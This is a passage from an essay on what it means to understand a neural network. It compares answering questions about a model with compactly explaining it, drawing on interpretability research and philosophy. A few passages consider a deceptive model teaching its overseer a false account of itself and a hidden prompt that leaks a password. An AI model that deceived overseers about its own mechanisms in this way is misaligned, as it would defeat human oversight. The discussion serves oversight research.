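This gives Wilkenfeld an answer to Humphreys. Most people learn the Sheffer-stroke system by brute memorisation, so its small number of parts gives them no usable kernel. Wilkenfeld also considers his six-year-old daughter, who knows that he is late because a meeting ran long and seems to understand why he is late without having compressed anything. He replies that his account only ranks people by how well they understand. His wife has sat through such meetings and can infer much more from being told that one ran long, so she understands his lateness better.

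A third worry is that usefulness alone explains what understanding is, and compression adds nothing. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding involves applying what one already has to new cases, and that caring about how much new information someone can get from how little is already caring about compression. Others might object that the world is too complicated for simplicity to matter. He replies that whatever someone has when they understand a complicated thing must fit in their head, so it has to be simpler than the thing. This is a good argument that human understanding is compact wherever it exists, but it doesn't show that people can understand a given network.

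Wilkenfeld's view also separates the two standards sharply. He says that a scientist who only knows which button starts a program that produces predictions does not understand much, and neither does someone who only knows whom to ask. The same applies to an overseer who reads answers off a screen, unless the answers help her build her own kernel.

### Judging sparse autoencoders by the bit

Researchers usually prefer sparse autoencoders that use as few dictionary entries as possible on each input for a given error. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that they should prefer short descriptions instead. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, says which entries are active and how strongly. If *L*₀ entries are active out of *D*, and each strength takes *B* bits, the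 cost per token is at most about

*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

One published autoencoder for a layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active at a time. Identifying the active entries and giving the strength of each at 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The autoencoder loses some of the information, so this comparison overstates its advantage.

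The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one entry is ever active, so the dictionary gets the best possible score on the usual measure, sparsity, but it is just a lookup table. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits per token. That figure seems to come from multiplying the two bracketed terms in the formula instead of adding them. The correct result is about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405, so the sparsest description is not always the shortest.

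The group then trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal error. The smallest dictionaries contained fragments and dots, and the largest contained what looked like whole digits from the data. The dictionary with the shortest description contained pen strokes that many digits share. Choosing the shortest description also discourages feature splitting, a fault in which a dictionary with entries for *A* and *B* gains a needless third entry for "*A* and *B* together". The extra entry always reduces the average number of active entries, but it shortens the description only if *A* and *B* occur together often enough.

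Besides brevity, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each entry separately and add up the results. Otherwise, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary might have to consider more than 312 million pairs of entries, as well as larger combinations.

Their calculation leaves out the size of the dictionary, which matters a great deal for the compact-explanation standard. The sender transmits the dictionary only once, so its contribution to the message length per token becomes negligible over a long text. But a person who wants to understand the layer still has to learn the dictionary. With 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, the dictionary for a single layer contains 19.2 million numbers, which describe the layer's activations without explaining how the model computes them.

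In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits it takes to state, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, and the paper treats the choice among them as an open question. The choice matters in practice because two research groups have studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent and a measure of how abstract an interpretation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find circuit research weak by Friedman and Kitcher's ideal, because researchers mostly explain one circuit at a time and pay little attention to how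 circuits fit together.

### Taking the weights apart

In early 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the minimum description length principle to the weights themselves. They start from the observation that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Their method writes the full list of weights *θ* as a sum of components:

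*θ* ≈ *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be such that most of them are unnecessary on any one input. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. Ideally, one component would hold that fact, and removing it would not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors.

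Later versions of the approach needed less computation. The next one, described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), used simpler pieces and trained a separate function to predict which of them each input needs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then took apart a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They got 9,972 active pieces, of which the model needs about 205, or 2.1%, at each position in a text.

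The paper also explains why it is not enough to explain inputs one at a time. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example, each built to reproduce the model's output on that example and marked as unnecessary on all others. The explanation of each example would be short and correct, but together the explanations would form a giant lookup table that showed nothing about how the model works. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay the same when someone removes any combination of the supposedly unnecessary components, wholly or partly. If it does, researchers can merge the explanations of two inputs into one that works for both, and in principle they could continue until they had explained the whole model.

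The decomposition passes this test only in part. When the researchers ran a 20-step search for the most damaging combination of removals, the outputs changed moderately, by 0.83 on their measure of divergence. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. The model also becomes less accurate when it keeps only the pieces that the method marks as necessary, predicting text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training.

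The account of the whole model isn't short either. Each piece is two lists containing a total of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the part of the network. The 9,972 active pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, and they replace about 28 million weights. The description is much shorter only when it covers what the model uses on one input. An account of the whole model could be shorter only if the pieces could be described in fewer words than they have numbers. Many pieces do have recognisable roles. The researchers changed how the model completes emoticons by editing a single piece by hand, although they say they chose this example because it looked easy.

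Even a much shorter list of pieces would not be a full explanation. The group's diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given input, but nobody can calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation. They acknowledge that they instead minimise the description length of the weights in use, which they call "merely a proxy measure", and say that the field has no principled way to measure how simple a piece of computation is.

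### Short for a computer and short for a person

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to supply some of the missing theory in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They start from the two-part code, treating the rule as the explanation and the exceptions as the corrections needed to recover the model's exact behaviour. In ordinary science, the data are noisy, so it makes sense to trade one part against the other. But a network's weights are fully known, so they propose fixing the largest acceptable error in advance and then looking for the shortest explanation within it. The error limit applies to each component, so an explanation can't pass by getting the right outputs in the wrong way.

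They then divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length of the description of the components and how they connect, which a computer can measure and reduce. The second is how much it takes to relate each component to concepts a person has, which depends on the person. Breaking a model into different components improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds to the reader's difficulty. Replacing many simple components with a few intricate ones could fail this test, much as replacing the usual logical connectives with the Sheffer stroke does.

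Interpretability researchers generally hope that shorter explanations will also be easier for people to understand, because the regularities that help a model solve a task are often the ones people use to think about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this hope as a conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of a system that has learned to explain the world. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and they describe how it could fail. A model might rely on "alien concepts" that no human can grasp, and an explanation in those terms could be short, faithful and complete but useless to a human reader.

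Gauderis and colleagues prove their results without assuming the conjecture, but they do not test the framework on a trained network. They also note that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power. A rule that fits on one line may take impractically long to apply, so the definition of a compact explanation limits the computation needed to use it as well as its length.

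## Cases that meet one standard and fail the other

A definition of understanding can be wrong because it includes cases in which nobody understands anything, so meeting it isn't sufficient, or because it excludes cases in which somebody does, so meeting it isn't necessary. Philosophers look for such mistakes by inventing extreme cases. Two well-known ones, an oracle and a giant lookup table, are decades older than the dispute about neural networks. The code that trained a model and a person who relies on an expert are more ordinary cases, but just as useful.

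### An oracle that predicts everything

Deutsch (1996), in *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality*, argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for predicting observations. He imagines that an alien scientist gives us a machine that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. If instrumentalists were right, we would then need theories only for entertainment. Deutsch argues that we would need them as much as ever:

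1. The oracle responds only when someone describes an experiment to it, so its users must already know which experiments to ask about.
2. Given the design of a spaceship and the plan of a test flight, it could predict how the ship would perform, but it could not design the ship.
3. If it predicted that the ship would explode on take-off, it could not tell anyone how to prevent the explosion.
4. To prevent it, engineers would have to find out what might cause it, and for that they would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work.
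5. The oracle would therefore replace experiments, not theories. It would save the cost of laboratories and the lives of test pilots, and leave the explaining to people.

Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle. We "type in" a question by building the apparatus for an experiment, and the world gives the result when we run it. Nobody thinks that access to the physical world is the same as understanding physics.

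Anyone with a model's weights has an oracle for its responses, because they can run it. A tool that only predicts those responses may be faster than running the model, but it provides no more understanding if Deutsch is right that correct predictions, however many, are not enough.

He slightly understates how much the oracle could help with the exploding ship. An engineer could give it one modified design after another until it predicted that a ship would survive. If the ship has 300 parts and replacing one would fix the fault, she needs at most 300 questions, and she doesn't need to understand why the ship explodes. If she has to replace two parts at once, there are 44,850 pairs to try, and with ten parts there are about 10¹⁸ combinations. She can fix simple faults by trial and error, but she needs to know where to look when a fault involves many parts.

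The question-answering standard also allows questions that Deutsch's oracle cannot take. Suppose a better oracle answers why-questions and universal questions. It might explain that the ship would explode because vibration from the engine cracks a fuel line. The engineer could also get a design from it by writing an exact specification and using universal questions to find a file that meets it, one bit at a time, much as an auditor could find the prompt that leaks a password. A file of a million bits would take about a million questions, and she may not understand the working design at all.

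Most of the argument fails against this oracle, except the point that users must know what to ask. Someone has to write the specification, and it will not contain a requirement that nobody thought of. In Deutsch's example, the forecast is for wind, which might come from a nearby area of high pressure or a distant hurricane. He would take more precautions against the hurricane. The better oracle could tell him which it was, but a person who had never heard of hurricanes might not think to ask.

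A defender of Deutsch could reply that an answer to a why-question is an explanation, so the better oracle no longer shows that prediction is enough. That is correct, but then Deutsch's argument refutes the question-answering standard only when the questions are limited to predictions.

Deutsch's chapter also challenges the compact-explanation standard. Suppose someone memorises a formula that gives the position of any planet at any time. The formula covers infinitely more cases than the astronomical archives, but Deutsch holds that it expresses no more understanding of the planets' motions than the archives do. Understanding those motions requires something like general relativity's account of how matter curves space and time. The formula is short, accurate, general and easy to apply, so these qualities are not sufficient for understanding if the only test is whether the predictions are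 correct. This is another reason to require that an account of a network match its computation as well as its outputs.

### A table of every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers first list every conversation of that length in which one side always speaks sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the user replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and continues in the same way. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

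A similar machine can test the question-answering standard. Its table contains every question up to a certain length about a model, with the correct answer beside each. The machine finds the question and prints the answer, so it is always right and uses very little computation per answer. Because the table can include why-questions and universal questions, the machine meets this standard, which Deutsch's oracle would not. It fails the compact-explanation standard because the table is far longer than the model. If Block is right that looking things up is not understanding, then correct answers are not sufficient for understanding, whatever the questions are.

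Nobody could ever build the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. Block's own machine is even less feasible. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He answers that the size does not matter, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and a single logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim.

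The lookup table refutes the question-answering standard as a definition of understanding, but not as a test for real tools. The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot make a similar distinction about Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation. They argue that he never meant the test to define thinking. As McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, they think Turing needed only the claim that any machine that does well on the test in the actual world does in fact think. Likewise, a real tool that correctly answers an open-ended range of questions about a model must have a more efficient method than looking up the answers. That method may not involve an explanation, though, because the tool might just hold a copy of the model's weights and do a great deal of computing.

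The budget in the definition limits the work done for each answer. Looking up an answer takes little work, so excluding the table would require a limit on storage as well. McDermott describes such a proposal by Dowe and Hajek, who would require a program that takes Turing's test to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. Block considers a related amendment requiring a machine to avoid an exponential explosion of search, and points out that anyone who adopts it has stopped judging by behaviour alone. Similarly, a limit on a tool's size would bring the question-answering standard closer to the compact-explanation standard.

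Even then, the limit would not exclude another of Block's machines, which calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so types whatever the person would have typed. It does not need exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thinks this machine is not intelligent either. The equivalent for a neural network is a copy of its weights, which predicts everything the network does without explaining any of it.

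Small tables are practical, as the bank's list of 128 decisions shows, and the makers of an interpretability tool could store the answers to 10,000 known test questions. A high score on a fixed list of questions is therefore weak evidence that the tool meets either standard, unless examiners can add questions of their own. Block suggests that a machine might do as well in conversation as a bored or distracted person by combining a few stored conversations with tricks. His example is Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that reacted to keywords. If a user mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

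Some critics dispute Block's argument that his machine lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows this lack. A table of correct answers about one fixed model would not show it in the same way. McDermott argues that Block's machine might be intelligent. A computer could take a program that models a mind and automatically rewrite it until every reply was worked out in advance. He says that if we would credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the rewritten one with the same states.

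McDermott's argument may hold for intelligence, but it is less convincing for explanation. Someone who had only the table of answers for parity might use it for years without noticing the rule that explains every entry.

### The training recipe

A network's training recipe consists of its architecture, its training data and the code that adjusts its weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people currently understand networks best at this level. A network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand in courses, but nobody understands the trained network's millions of weights in the same way. Someone who knows the architecture, the learning rule and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) can also build variants for new tasks, whereas the finished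 weights are of little use beyond the task they perform.

Lillicrap and Kording say that understanding has so far required compactness, and they doubt that networks trained on complex tasks have a compact description. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. For Go, nobody has found a short list of rules that plays well, and any list a player has leaves out others that would help a lot. Recognising ordinary objects also takes a lot of miscellaneous knowledge. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

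Lillicrap and Kording themselves admit something close to the main objection. They cannot say how a trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already described this situation. Researchers who train an artificial network know every connection, the learning rule and all the training data, but they still have to ask what it would mean to understand how the network computes.

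The recipe does explain how the network came about, and it answers some questions about the network. For example, it may show why a network trained without pictures of foxes fails to recognise one. But it does not show what a given neuron represents or whether any prompt makes a chatbot leak a password. People can therefore understand the training process without being able to answer most questions about the trained network. For this to show that the question-answering standard is unnecessary, understanding the process would have to count as understanding the network, and the admission about cats and dogs suggests that it does not.

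The recipe may not even be short once the training data is included. A million photographs of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, while 60 million weights of four bytes each take up 0.24 gigabytes. Lillicrap and Kording treat the data as incompressible and count only the rest of the recipe as compact. But a program that learns Go purely by playing against itself needs no data beyond the rules. If its developers fix the random numbers and the hardware, a few pages of code determine every weight, and therefore the program's move in every position.

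The training recipe for a game-playing program is a short, exact and complete description of it. But to find out what the program would do in one position, someone would have to repeat the entire training and then run the finished network. The recipe fails the compact-explanation standard only because the standard requires that people can derive the behaviour from the explanation with acceptable effort. Without that requirement, a few pages of training code would count as an understanding of the trained program.

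Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth helps to describe what the recipe lacks. As Bennett (2012) explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, it measures how much computation it takes to produce an object from a description of nearly minimal size. His definition has two parameters:

An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits.

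So any program that prints the object in fewer than *d* steps must be at least about *s* bits longer than the shortest program for it. A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million random digits are shallow too, because no program for them is much shorter than one that contains the digits and prints them. A deep object has a short program that takes a long time to run. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) describes the same trade-off. The shortest program for a string may run for a very long time, while a program that simply contains the string can print it almost at once.

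Suppose the Go recipe is 100,000 bits long and takes 10²⁰ steps to run, while the finished weights are a billion bits long and a computer can print them in about a billion steps. A compact explanation would have to be much shorter than the weights and much quicker to use than the recipe. If the weights were 10¹⁵-deep with 900 million bits of significance, every program that produced them in fewer than 10¹⁵ steps would be at least about 900 million bits long, so none could be both short and quick. Even that would not rule out a compact explanation, because an explanation does not have to reproduce the weights exactly. Real values for these invented numbers would be hard to get, since proving that an object is deep takes an exponential amount of work.

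Bennett also mentions an extreme case in which a short source of answers is useless. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. In a suitable programming language, a list of answers for every program of up to 40 bits could have about a trillion entries. The first 40 binary digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Omega contain the same information, but nobody could extract the answers in a reasonable time. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes many other deep objects easy to compute. The full list of answers to the halting problem is wise but Omega is not. A compact explanation of a network would need to be easy to use, like the list, but far shorter than the network.

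A compact explanation may also exist but be very hard to find. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if it takes too much computation to find a nearly minimal program for it from the object itself. If trained networks are cryptic, researchers could have all the weights of a network and still be unable to find its compact explanation.

### Relying on an expert

Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but the skill belongs to his opponents. Someone who answers questions about a model by phoning an expert is in a similar position. If the call fits the budget, she satisfies the question-answering definition because she answers everything correctly, even though she has no kernel of her own in Wilkenfeld's sense.

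Unlike Jones, she might learn something from what she passes on. Philosophers disagree about whether she could understand why something is so just by being told. Alison Hills argues that testimony can justify a belief but is not usually a good way to gain understanding. Linda Zagzebski thinks that a person has to grasp a connection first-hand, and that a good teacher can at best recreate the conditions in which a student might grasp it. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a young boy asks why his house burned down, and his father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy doesn't know how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he knows the cause but does not understand why the house burned down.

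Boyd replies in *Testifying Understanding* that such examples seem convincing because they involve things that are hard to understand. Suppose someone who knows a little about baseball sees a pitcher deliberately let a batter go to first base for free. Her friend explains that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. Boyd thinks she can understand the decision directly from what her friend says, because what she already knows makes it easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to Zagzebski, which is that nobody can believe something on another person's behalf either, yet people pass on knowledge by telling each other things all the time.

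In *Understanding and knowing*, Sliwa defends the more radical view that understanding is nothing more than knowledge. If so, Pritchard's boy just needs to know more, such as that a bad connection gets hot and that heat can set wood alight. Pritchard himself says we should expect someone who learns that the moon's gravity causes the tides to keep asking questions until she sees how the cause produces the effect. A tool that takes follow-up questions is well suited to this kind of inquiry.

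The disagreement matters less for an interpretability tool than it might seem, because both sides can accept that the value of an answer depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a programmer "kill a process" (stop a program), and the tool reports that the model treated "kill" as a threat. An overseer who has never studied neural networks can understand this, and she may guess that the model will also refuse to help "execute a command". If the tool instead reports that dictionary entry 11,204 in layer 18 suppressed the usual reply, she is in the same position as the boy, even if the report is accurate.

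The answer about "kill" lets her understand one refusal without a compact account of the whole model, so such an account is not necessary for understanding a single piece of behaviour. To find out how much she has learned, someone could take the tool away and ask her about a new case. If she can predict what the model will do, she has some understanding of her own. If she has to consult the tool each time, she meets the question-answering standard only with the tool's help.

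The difference matters when the tool makes mistakes. Deutsch points out that real weather forecasts are imperfect, and that forecasters' explanations help people judge how far to trust them. The overseer can test the answer about "kill" by rewording the request, but she can do much less with a bare statement that the model found the request unsafe.

To understand the whole model by knowing answers to questions about it, a person would need a great many answers. If Sliwa is right, enough knowledge of the right kind would amount to understanding, whether or not it was compact. But there could be millions of facts about a large network, so Wilkenfeld's point that understanding has to fit in someone's head would apply here too.

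## Whether answers add up to an explanation, and explanations yield answers

A person with enough correct answers about a model might be able to work out how it operates, and someone who already knew how it operated might be able to answer any question about it. If both were always possible, the choice between the standards would hardly matter, because meeting one would lead to the other. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which questions are enough to find the explanation for one simple kind of machine.

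### Learning a machine from its answers

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. It accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. An automaton for parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and every 1 switches it from one to the other. A diagram of those two states is a compact explanation that covers strings of every length.

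Suppose the automaton is in a sealed box. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gave a method, now known as L*, for finding the automaton's diagram with two kinds of question. A membership question asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence question asks whether a proposed diagram is correct. If it is not, the reply includes a counterexample, a string that the automaton and the diagram treat differently.

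L* assumes that two strings lead to the same state until it finds evidence that they don't. For parity, it works like this:

1. It asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. The machine accepts only 1, so it must have at least two states.
2. It asks about 10 and 11, to find out where each symbol leads from the new state. The machine accepts 10 and rejects 11.
3. Every move now leads to a state that L* already has, so it proposes the two-state diagram and learns that it is correct.

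That took five membership questions and one equivalence question. If the proposal had been wrong, L* would have used the counterexample to add a state and tried again. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the running time as polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. So for machines of this kind, answers add up to an explanation quickly, as long as someone can answer the equivalence questions.

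The five membership answers would prove very little by themselves, because infinitely many automata give the same five answers, including one that computes parity for every string except one string of 20 symbols. If the learner knows how many states the machine has, only finitely many candidates remain, but finding the right one can still take an enormous number of membership questions.

### A lock with a 20-bit code

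An electronic lock that opens for exactly one 20-bit code can be described as an automaton with 22 states: one for each number of correct bits so far, from 0 to 20, and one for "already wrong". Its explanation is tiny, just the code and a sentence about what the code does.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes, and each failed attempt rules out only one. Someone who can only try codes may need 1,048,575 attempts to be certain of the right one, and trying 10,000 different codes gives about a 1% chance of finding it. Angluin proved that, in general, a code of *n* bits can require 2ⁿ − 1 such attempts.

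One universal question is enough to find the code if the reply includes a counterexample, because the only counterexample to "no code opens the lock" is the code itself. Yes-or-no replies would also reveal the code in 20 questions if each question halved the remaining codes, as in the search for a leaking prompt. But asking yes-or-no questions about one complete 22-state diagram at a time is no better than trying the codes one by one, because each "no" rules out only that diagram.

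When nobody can answer equivalence questions, Angluin suggests testing the proposed diagram on random inputs. If the diagram is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the probability that it passes *q* random tests is at most (1 − ε)^*q*. For an error rate of 1%, 459 tests bring this probability below 1%. However, a diagram in which the lock never opens is wrong about only one input in a million, the code that opens it, so it would pass the same 459 tests more than 99.9% of the time.

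Language models have far more possible inputs than the lock. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note that a method with access only to a model's outputs may have to try every text up to a given length to check a claim about all of them. They conclude that verification is practical only for sets of inputs with a structure that the method can use.

These limits apply to people who see only a machine's outputs. A locksmith could take the lock apart and read the code, and researchers can look at a network's weights and activations.

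### Extracting automata from neural networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answered membership questions about a recurrent network by running it, and used its activations to help answer equivalence questions. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its activations after each symbol.

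To answer equivalence questions, they divided the possible activations into regions and treated each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. They compared it with the automaton L* had proposed. When the two disagreed about a string, they ran the network to see which was wrong, and either had a counterexample to the proposal or split one of the rougher automaton's regions. Complete agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

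The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each of seven networks trained on standard test languages. It also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net" as an address. Random sampling found no new errors in 400 seconds.

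But the method never produced a good explanation of the email network. The last complete automaton it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied a similar method to small, one-layer transformers and recovered the intended automaton in 17 of 18 runs on six simple languages. They also found that a transformer that has learned the wrong language can still get a perfect score under a common way of scoring such models.

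The transformers failed to learn parity and were accurate only on strings shorter than those in their training data. Near the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only about half the time. The two-state diagram is a compact explanation of parity, but it does not explain these networks, because they do not compute parity.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a way to approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, in which each move between states carries a number. They first show that a recurrent calculation can reproduce the transformer's attention step. They then tabulate the output for every pairing of two strings up to a chosen length, and compress the table into an automaton. The method is far from explaining a practical language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even strings of at most two tokens would require a table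 with about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

### Whether predicting a model requires understanding it

Steinhardt hopes that training can do what these hand-built methods cannot. He argues that training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations rewards complete understanding of the model, and that a large enough assistant with enough data would presumably reach it.

The lock shows how this incentive can fail. If the assistant trains on 100,000 random codes for a 20-bit lock, there is about a 90% chance that none of them opens it. Always predicting "it stays shut" would then be right on every training example, so training would not reward the assistant for learning the code. More data would solve the problem for this lock, but not for a language model with 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, one of which reveals a password.

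Steinhardt's training tasks also include predicting what happens when an experimenter changes a model's internals, and finding neurons that switch a behaviour on or off. These tasks can uncover mechanisms that ordinary inputs almost never trigger. Suppose a network controls the lock and one neuron becomes highly active when the correct code is entered. Forcing that neuron to a high value opens the lock, so an assistant trained on many such changes could learn that the lock has a secret code without ever seeing the code. His claim is more plausible for this kind of training, although the assistant still has no incentive to learn what the tasks don't test.

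Even if an assistant understood a model completely, its understanding might not be compact, because it could predict the model perfectly by containing a copy of it. A recent philosophical account of why people value understanding helps explain why training for accuracy might lead to something like this.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that people need to know whom to trust and learn from, so they look for robust competence, the ability to keep succeeding when conditions change. A good track record is weak evidence of this, since two students with the same exam marks may do very differently on a new kind of problem. People therefore test for understanding, for example by asking someone to explain the principle or say what would happen in an imagined case.

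Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of its structure that makes the subject more predictable. People don't need to store separately what they can predict, so understanding makes compression possible. But Queloz and Beckmann deny that the two are the same, and call compression the "shadow" of understanding. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating common words, but this wouldn't have helped them predict where Venus would be next month.

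Kepler exploited regularities in how the planets move, while the stenographer exploited regularities in how Brahe wrote. This difference helps show what makes a compression useful for understanding. A compact explanation of a network has to exploit patterns in what the network computes, whereas a zip file of its weights exploits patterns in a list of numbers.

Queloz and Beckmann express the aim of forming a mental model *M* as minimising

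*L*(future data given *M*) + *λL*(*M*)

This is the two-part code again, applied to future data, with *λ* setting how much brevity matters. Brevity matters a great deal for people, because their memories are limited and they have to demonstrate and teach what they understand. When accuracy matters most, Queloz and Beckmann expect "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

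If they are right, training an assistant only to predict a model would bring us closer to answering any question about the model, but not to a compact explanation of it. Steinhardt does propose two ways to encourage brevity. The assistant might have to pass its information through a short list of concepts, as in his group's Predictive Concept Decoders, or training might reward it for how well people do with its help. A short list limits what the assistant can pass on about one input, but the assistant can still be as complicated as the model. Rewarding it for people's success is more promising, particularly if they must later handle new cases without the assistant.

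Reliable answers from a tool are also weaker evidence of a compact explanation than the same answers from a person. Queloz and Beckmann defend probing by saying that it is difficult, at least for humans, to explain, predict and handle imagined cases consistently without a mental model of the subject. A tool with a copy of a network's weights could do the predicting, and simulate many of the imagined cases, without any compact account of the network.

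### A model as a teacher

A model might teach a person an explanation of itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes extended conversations in which a language model works out what its user knows and misunderstands, and tailors its explanations accordingly. The goal is to improve the user's mental model of the language model.

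Kim and colleagues build on earlier research in which chess grandmasters learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then introduce a new concept through puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. All the examples in the paper, including this one, are hypothetical. Kim and colleagues argue for a direction of research and do not test a method.

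In line with the compact-explanation standard, this proposal aims for the person to understand, so a tool that only answers correctly would not be enough. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation may sacrifice completeness and miss important behaviours, especially if the model is deceptive. They think methods that inspect a model's internals directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. A deceptive model that knew the lock's code could teach its user that the lock never opens, and the user would then have a short explanation that was wrong about the one input that opens it.

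One possible safeguard is what Kim and colleagues call "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while disabling or amplifying parts of it, then compare its answers with what they observe. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with the results of each change. Kim and colleagues suggest that this could expose contradictions, but they have not shown that it would.

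The effectiveness of such teaching would also be hard to measure, because the user's replies shape the lesson and two people may learn different things from the same model. And a conversation doesn't automatically produce a diagram or a set of rules that others can check. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary, which the user and the model could revise together.

### From an explanation to the answers

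An explanation sometimes makes questions about a model easy to answer. Anyone who knows that a model computes parity can tell at once that, for every input, flipping any two bits leaves the output unchanged.

But even an exact, complete and short explanation can leave a universal question unanswered. Suppose a different lock runs each code through a scrambling function, as websites do with passwords, and opens if the result matches a stored number. An engineer might know every step and be able to work out in moments what the lock does with any given code. Such functions are designed to be impractical to run backwards, though, so if the code is long enough, the engineer can't answer an auditor who asks for a code that opens the lock.

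The commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao's essay, who thought that no person could answer every question about a model without delegating to another system, raised a more general problem. Besides that strict goal, the commenter considered two weaker ones:

- The person could take a long time over each question and look up only the relevant details. The commenter replied that a perfect answer would still require all the detail, because of possible hidden structure.
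- The person could give up on proof and use heuristic arguments, which might still be much more reliable than pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this. But some components compensate when an experimenter disables others, and some attention heads push against the answer that the rest of the model favours. Both make such arguments hard in practice. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call this goal ambitious.

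The lock example supports the commenter's worry about hidden structure. The claim that the lock never opens fits almost everything it does, and only the part that stores the code shows that the claim is wrong.

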